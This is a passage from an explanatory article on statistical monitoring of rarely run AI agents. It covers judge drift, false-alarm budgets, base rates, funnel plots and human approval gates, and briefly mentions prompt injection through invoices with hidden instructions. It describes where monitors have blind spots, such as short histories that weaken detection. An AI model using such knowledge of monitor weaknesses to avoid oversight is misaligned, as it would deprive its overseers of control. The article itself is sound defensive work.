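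Li tested this on scored chatbot responses and summaries, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the anchors detected the change in all 60 response streams and 50 of the 60 summary streams. The method never wrongly attributed the change to the system, but that error was unlikely because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacted only to falling scores. Stricter scoring instructions were a harder test because they lowered the system's scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 response streams and in every summary stream. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent anchor scores, raised false alarms in 75% of the response streams in which nothing had changed.

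Detecting the more lenient judge on the responses took a median of 498 items. At one item a month that would take over 41 years, but the invoice agent's owner doesn't have to wait for new runs. Li rescored one anchor for every five items, so the delay corresponds to about 100 anchor scores, which a team can collect in an afternoon. At Li's prices, scoring 200 anchors costs about 31 cents, though logs of whole runs would be longer and cost more to score. Finding 200 examples with reliable human verdicts is harder. They would have to come from the whole fleet or from test runs with planted misuse, and published sets of such examples would help every team with rarely run agents.

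When an agent has few past runs, the owner can take a simpler precaution, which is to keep the full logs and have the current judge rescore every past run whenever it scores a new one. This helps because, as Kaplan points out, a judge's errors largely cancel out in a comparison if they are the same before and after. The invoice agent has 12 past runs, so its 13th would need 13 reviews instead of one, and no score would come from last year's judge.

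## What false-alarm rate is fair to an agent that runs rarely

Once a team has comparable runs, it still has to decide how unusual a run must be before somebody investigates. If a company has one agent that runs every day and another that runs every month, treating them equally can mean at least four things, which lead to very different thresholds. Mistakes affect people rather than the agents. After a false alarm, the owner has to explain the run, and a missed theft harms the suppliers whose records were in it.

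### Four kinds of equal treatment

The usual choice is to give every agent the same false-alarm rate per run. At 1%, an agent that runs daily has 3.65 false alarms a year on average, and one that runs monthly has 0.12, or about one every eight years.

The daily agent's owner could object that this means 30 times as much work. If both agents had 3.65 false alarms a year, the monthly agent's rate would be 30% per run. A quarterly agent would need a rate of 91%, so the monitor would flag nearly every run.

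A third option is to give all three agents the same detection rate. Suppose an abnormal run lies three true standard deviations above the true mean, and the limits are based on one year of normally distributed runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor detects such a run 66% of the time for the daily agent, but only 45% for the monthly agent and 14% for the quarterly one, because their limits must allow for more uncertainty. To reach 66% for all three, the team would have to accept false alarms on 3% of the monthly agent's normal runs and 10% of the quarterly agent's.

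| Agent | False alarms per year at 1% per run | Rate per run that gives 3.65 a year | Detection rate at 1% per run | Rate per run that gives 66% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3.65 | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Monthly | 0.12 | 30% | 45% | 3% |
| Quarterly | 0.04 | 91% | 14% | 10% |

The last option is the same expected loss, which puts a price on both kinds of mistake. Let π be the chance that a run is compromised, α the false-alarm rate, d the detection rate, C the cost of investigating a false alarm and M the cost of missing a compromised run. The expected loss per run is then

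(1 − π) · α · C + π · (1 − d) · M

If one run in 10,000 is compromised, an investigation costs $400 and a missed compromise costs $400,000, then at a 1% false-alarm rate the expected loss per run is about $18 for the daily agent and $26 for the monthly agent. Raising the monthly agent's rate to 2% lowers its loss to about $25, but beyond that the extra false alarms cost more than the additional detections save. No rate brings its loss down to the daily agent's, because its monitor has less information. The company can only choose the rate that minimises each agent's expected loss.

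Consequences like these can matter more than accuracy. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, analysed monitors that restart an AI agent when it seems to be failing. With the monitor's accuracy fixed at 90%, restarting could lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending entirely on how likely the new attempt was to succeed.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can also be unfair if it relies on a short history. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from English hospitals, which had to reduce infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA from a one-year baseline. One hospital trust had 37 cases the year before the baseline year and 23 in the baseline year. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and it missed its target in the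 first three, largely because it had been lucky in the baseline year.

### Looser thresholds for rare agents

The owner of a single monthly agent has a good case for a loose threshold. Even a false-alarm rate of 30% would produce, on average, fewer than four false alarms a year. Each run also matters more, since one monthly run is 8% of the agent's activity for the year and one daily run is 0.3%. If a monitor misses ongoing misuse, its next chance to catch it comes a day later with a daily agent but a month later with a monthly one.

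The argument is weaker for a company with 1,000 agents that run monthly. The table shows the company's review load if each investigation takes four hours, as the Abnormal AI survey suggests.

| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms per month | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 40 |
| 3% | 30 | 120 |
| 7.7% | 77 | 308 |
| 30% | 304 | 1,217 |

At a 30% false-alarm rate, the company would need seven or eight people to investigate false alarms full time. The false alarms would also be spread unevenly across agents. If the team flags any run that is stranger than all 12 before it, the false-alarm rate averages 7.7%, but the true rate varies by chance from one history to another, and about 70 of the 1,000 agents would have a rate above 20%.

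The effect of false alarms depends on who receives them. A central team would see 77 a month and might soon stop reading alerts carefully. If the alerts went to the agents' owners instead, each owner would get about one false alarm a year. That is hardly a burden, but owners would get little practice at handling alerts and would probably remember that the last one was false.

### How many alerts are real

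People tend to judge an alert by the monitor's accuracy and forget how rare real attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only 2% of its alarms would be real.

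Axelsson concluded that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions a team expects, not with the number of events that could have caused a false alarm. He also cited research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. At the time, nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

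For the 1,000 monthly agents, assume again that one run in 10,000 is compromised, and that the monitor catches every compromised run at a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. The share of alerts that are real is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.077) = 0.13%

or about one in 770. In a year, the company would have 12,000 runs, of which about 1.2 would be compromised, and more than 900 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 1 in 10,000. A method based on ranks needs 9,999 past runs for that, which a monthly agent would take 833 years to produce.

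An alert can be worth investigating even if only one in 770 is real. A compromise is still 13 times as likely given the alert as it was before. At four hours each, 770 investigations take about 3,080 hours, or $308,000 at $100 an hour, which is worth spending if the compromise they find would have cost more.

What counts as a fair false-alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event and admitted that this choice needed more study. If a monitor flagged 1% of the invoice agent's individual reads instead of 1% of its runs, it would raise four false alarms in a normal run.

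The base rate may depend on how often an agent runs. Some attacks come in the material an agent processes, such as an invoice with hidden instructions. If each run is equally likely to meet one, the base rate is the same for daily and monthly agents. Other attacks, such as taking over an agent with stolen credentials, can happen at any time, whether or not the agent is running. If attackers take over 3.65% of agents a year, the chance that it has happened since the previous run is 1 in 10,000 for a daily agent but about 1 in 330 for a monthly one.

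The fair false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether attacks arrive with the work or follow the calendar. With limits on a single feature and the detection rates for a three-standard-deviation change, a daily agent with a 1% threshold has about 150 alerts for each real one. A monthly agent with a 30% threshold has about 3,200 if attacks arrive with the work, but only about 105 if they follow the calendar. If they follow the calendar, it is reasonable to allow both agents the same number of false alarms a year.

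### Dividing a false-alarm budget

A false-alarm budget is the share of normal runs that a team is willing to have flagged. The team has to say whether the budget applies to each check or to the whole monitor. Five independent checks that each flag 1% of normal runs together flag 4.9%. *agentnorm* therefore divides the budget between its checks. Its developer expects that a team promised a 1% false-alarm rate would mute the monitor within a week if the rate were 5%.

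Dividing the false-alarm budget among the checks keeps the total within budget even if the checks aren't independent, but each check then needs a longer history. With a total budget of 1%, each of five checks gets 0.2%, so the library requires 500 runs. The invoice agent has 12. If each of five independent checks flags any run that is stranger than all 12, a third of the agent's normal runs will trigger at least one check. The same rule would flag two-thirds of the normal runs of a quarterly agent with four past runs.

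The team can divide the budget unequally. Checks against declared limits should produce few false alarms if the limits are up to date, so the team can use those for tools and destinations and keep almost all of the statistical budget for the record count. It could also combine several features into one strangeness score, which needs only one share of the budget. *agentnorm* avoids this because a single score doesn't show the reviewer what was wrong with the run.

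A company can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of alerts that are false, across all its agents together, instead of limiting the share of normal runs that get flagged. England's healthcare regulator used this rate as a guide when it monitored death rates for about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 hospital trusts, nearly 200,000 data series in total. As Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain, keeping the rate below 10% usually led to a p-value threshold of about 0.1%, so the regulator fixed the threshold at that level. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

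The same approach works badly for rarely run agents. If one run out of 1,000 in a month is compromised, the standard procedure with a target of 10% would flag it only if its p-value were 0.01% or less. An agent with 12 runs doesn't have enough data to produce a p-value near that low without strong assumptions about the distribution.

### What a budget says about detection

According to *agentnorm*'s documentation, a monitor with an infinitely high threshold meets every false-alarm budget. The table gives more results from the *agentnorm* developer's tests with planted anomalies, at a budget of 1%. Before he planted any anomalies, the library flagged 0.7% of the 2,400 simulated runs, which was within budget.

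| Planted anomaly | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| A tool the agent has never used | 100% |
| Data that belongs to another customer | 100% |
| The same call ten times in a row | 100% |
| Three extra copies of normal calls | 98.7% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% |
| One result 30 times its usual size | 26.1% |
| One result 10 times its usual size | 4.8% |

All these results come from one monitor with one budget, so a team that knows only the budget can predict almost nothing about what the monitor will catch. The invoice agent's record counts vary much less than the simulated result sizes, which should make large results easier to spot, but its monitor has only 12 runs to learn from.

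Loosening the threshold helped only modestly. With a false-alarm budget of 20%, the library caught 30.7% of the tenfold results. If it used that whole budget, it flagged these anomalies only about one and a half times as often as normal runs, compared with about seven times as often with the 1% budget. The extra alerts from a loose threshold are therefore much weaker evidence than the alerts from a strict one, and a reviewer should give them less weight.

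### Funnel plots

Hospital regulators have a standard way to compare institutions of very different sizes. A funnel plot shows each hospital as a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate of deaths or infections on the vertical axis. If the overall rate is p, the 95% limits for a hospital with n cases are

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The limits are wide for small hospitals and get narrower as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

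For agents, the plot could show the share of runs that ended in an error. If the overall rate is 10%, the limits after a year are about 7% and 13% for an agent that runs daily, and the upper limit is 27% for one that runs monthly. A monthly agent with errors in three of its 12 runs (25%) is within its limits, while a daily agent with errors in 14% of its runs is above its upper limit. Ranking the agents by error rate would put the monthly agent far above the daily one, even though three errors in 12 runs could easily be chance.

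So the funnel plot gives agents roughly the same false-alarm rate however often they run. The rates vary because the number of errors has to be a whole number. Seaton and Manktelow (2012) examined this problem for hospital death rates in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*. A quarterly agent exceeds its upper limit of 39% if it makes at least two errors in four runs. This happens by chance 5.2% of the time, about twice the intended 2.5%.

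The plot is less likely to detect a rise in errors when an agent runs rarely. If the true error rate of both agents doubled to 20%, the daily agent would almost certainly be outside its limits after a year, but the monthly agent would have only a 21% chance of being outside its own. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, found the same problem with surgeons. The median UK surgeon in their data had performed 55 colon cancer operations in three years. With that many cases, a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate had about a 20% chance of being outside the limits. It took more than 200 cases to raise this to 90%. Harrison and colleagues warn that a result within the limits is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance, and recommend measuring more common outcomes and analysing rare ones for whole hospitals.

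Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Seaton, Barker and colleagues note in *What is the probability of detecting poorly performing hospitals using funnel plots?* that a large hospital may fall outside the limits because of a difference too small to matter. An agent that runs hourly would fall outside the limits after a year with an error rate of 10.7%.

The basic funnel plot assumes every hospital has the same true rate. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe models that allow for ordinary differences between hospitals by adding a variance τ² to the variance from chance, so the funnel stops narrowing at some point. If agents' true error rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the daily agent's upper limit rises from 13% to about 17%, but the monthly agent's rises only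 from 27% to 28%. The choice of model can determine who gets investigated. In one dataset of 88 hospitals, Pavlou and colleagues found seven outliers in total, but only two were outliers under all three methods they recommend.

A funnel plot also shows an agent's results over a year rather than in a single run. A team could use it to decide which agents to examine at an annual review, but not to determine whether the invoice agent's 13th run was compromised.

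### Responses between an alert and silence

The choice of threshold matters less if a flag doesn't always lead to a full investigation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring signals makes the system useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. Waiting suits a frequent agent better than a monthly one, whose next run may be four weeks away.

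A team could instead use two thresholds. For the invoice agent, a reviewer might spend 15 minutes on any run outside 359 to 441 records (7.7% of normal runs) and investigate fully only if it is outside 335 to 465 (1%). With 1,000 similar agents, this would take about 57 hours a month instead of 308. The 13th run, with 470 records, would get the full investigation.

The healthcare regulator worked in a similar way. Its staff first looked for innocent explanations, such as a change in how a hospital recorded its data. In one year, they took 42 of 85 alerts up with the hospital concerned. But people can explain away a real problem this way. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, had been triggering alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed its record-keeping. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures.

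When the monitor has too little evidence, it can report that instead of "normal". *agentnorm* does this for agent versions with no recorded history. Jain and Vedam built an audit that recommends restarting an agent, letting it continue, or neither. On 130 recorded runs of a coding agent, the audit was inconclusive in all 103 comparisons. Reporting "insufficient history" is more honest than a silent learning period, but it protects nobody unless it leads to another check. With a rank-based threshold of 1%, the invoice agent would get this verdict every month for more than eight years.

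One such check is to have a person review every run. A single monthly agent would need 12 reviews a year. For 1,000 such agents, at 15 minutes per review, this would take 250 hours a month, less than the 308 hours of full investigations at a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. However, the reviewers would see only about one compromised run a year among 12,000 and would probably become careless.

Random checks take less work. The healthcare regulator inspected the hospitals and other trusts that its data ranked as riskiest, plus a random sample of the rest. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006 inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations of compliance they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random one. The random inspections found problems that the screening had missed, and they covered standards for which the regulator had little or no data. Checking a random 5% of the agents'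 12,000 runs a year would mean 600 reviews. If one run in 10,000 is compromised, these reviews would find one about every 17 years, so they are mainly useful for discovering that compromised runs are much more common than anyone thought.

Requiring approval before high-impact actions seems more promising for agents like this one. The company could let the invoice agent read and match records freely but hold any email until a person approves it. If normal agents email in 2% of runs, 1,000 agents that each run monthly would need 20 approvals a month, or less than two hours of work at five minutes each. Unlike an alert after the run, a refusal keeps the supplier records inside the company. However, waiting for approval delays legitimate emails, and an approver who has never had reason to refuse one may stop reading them. The company also has to know in advance which actions are high-impact.

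### The cost data that would settle it

The choice between thresholds depends on a few numbers that most companies don't have. The table uses the 1,000 monthly agents again, with 12 past runs each, one compromised run in 10,000, $400 per false alarm and abnormal runs that lie three standard deviations above the mean. The last column shows how much a missed compromise must cost for each threshold to be cheaper than the stricter one above it or, in the first row, cheaper than having no monitor.

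| False-alarm rate per run | Detection rate | False alarms per year | Missed compromises per year | Minimum cost of a missed compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 120 | 0.66 | $90,000 |
| 3% | 66% | 360 | 0.41 | $380,000 |
| 7.7% | 82% | 923 | 0.22 | $1.2 million |
| 30% | 96% | 3,650 | 0.04 | $6 million |

The estimated loss from a missed compromise should include only what an alert could have prevented. If the records have already left the company when the alert arrives, investigating can limit later damage but can't undo the theft. A company can estimate the preventable loss from its own incidents and insurance claims. It can measure the burden of false alarms by recording how long each investigation takes, and whether reviewers become quicker or more careless as false alarms increase. Test runs with planted misuse would replace the assumed detection rates with measured ones.

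The base rate of compromise is harder to find and matters most. If compromises are ten times as common, every dollar figure in the last column falls to a tenth. If the risk of compromise builds up with time rather than with each run, at the 3.65% a year assumed earlier, the figures fall to about a thirtieth, and the 30% threshold pays for itself once a missed compromise costs about $200,000. A single company with 1.2 compromised runs a year would need decades to learn which assumption is right. Companies could learn this much sooner from shared incident reports if those included how often each compromised agent ran and whether the attack came through the agent's work or through stolen credentials.
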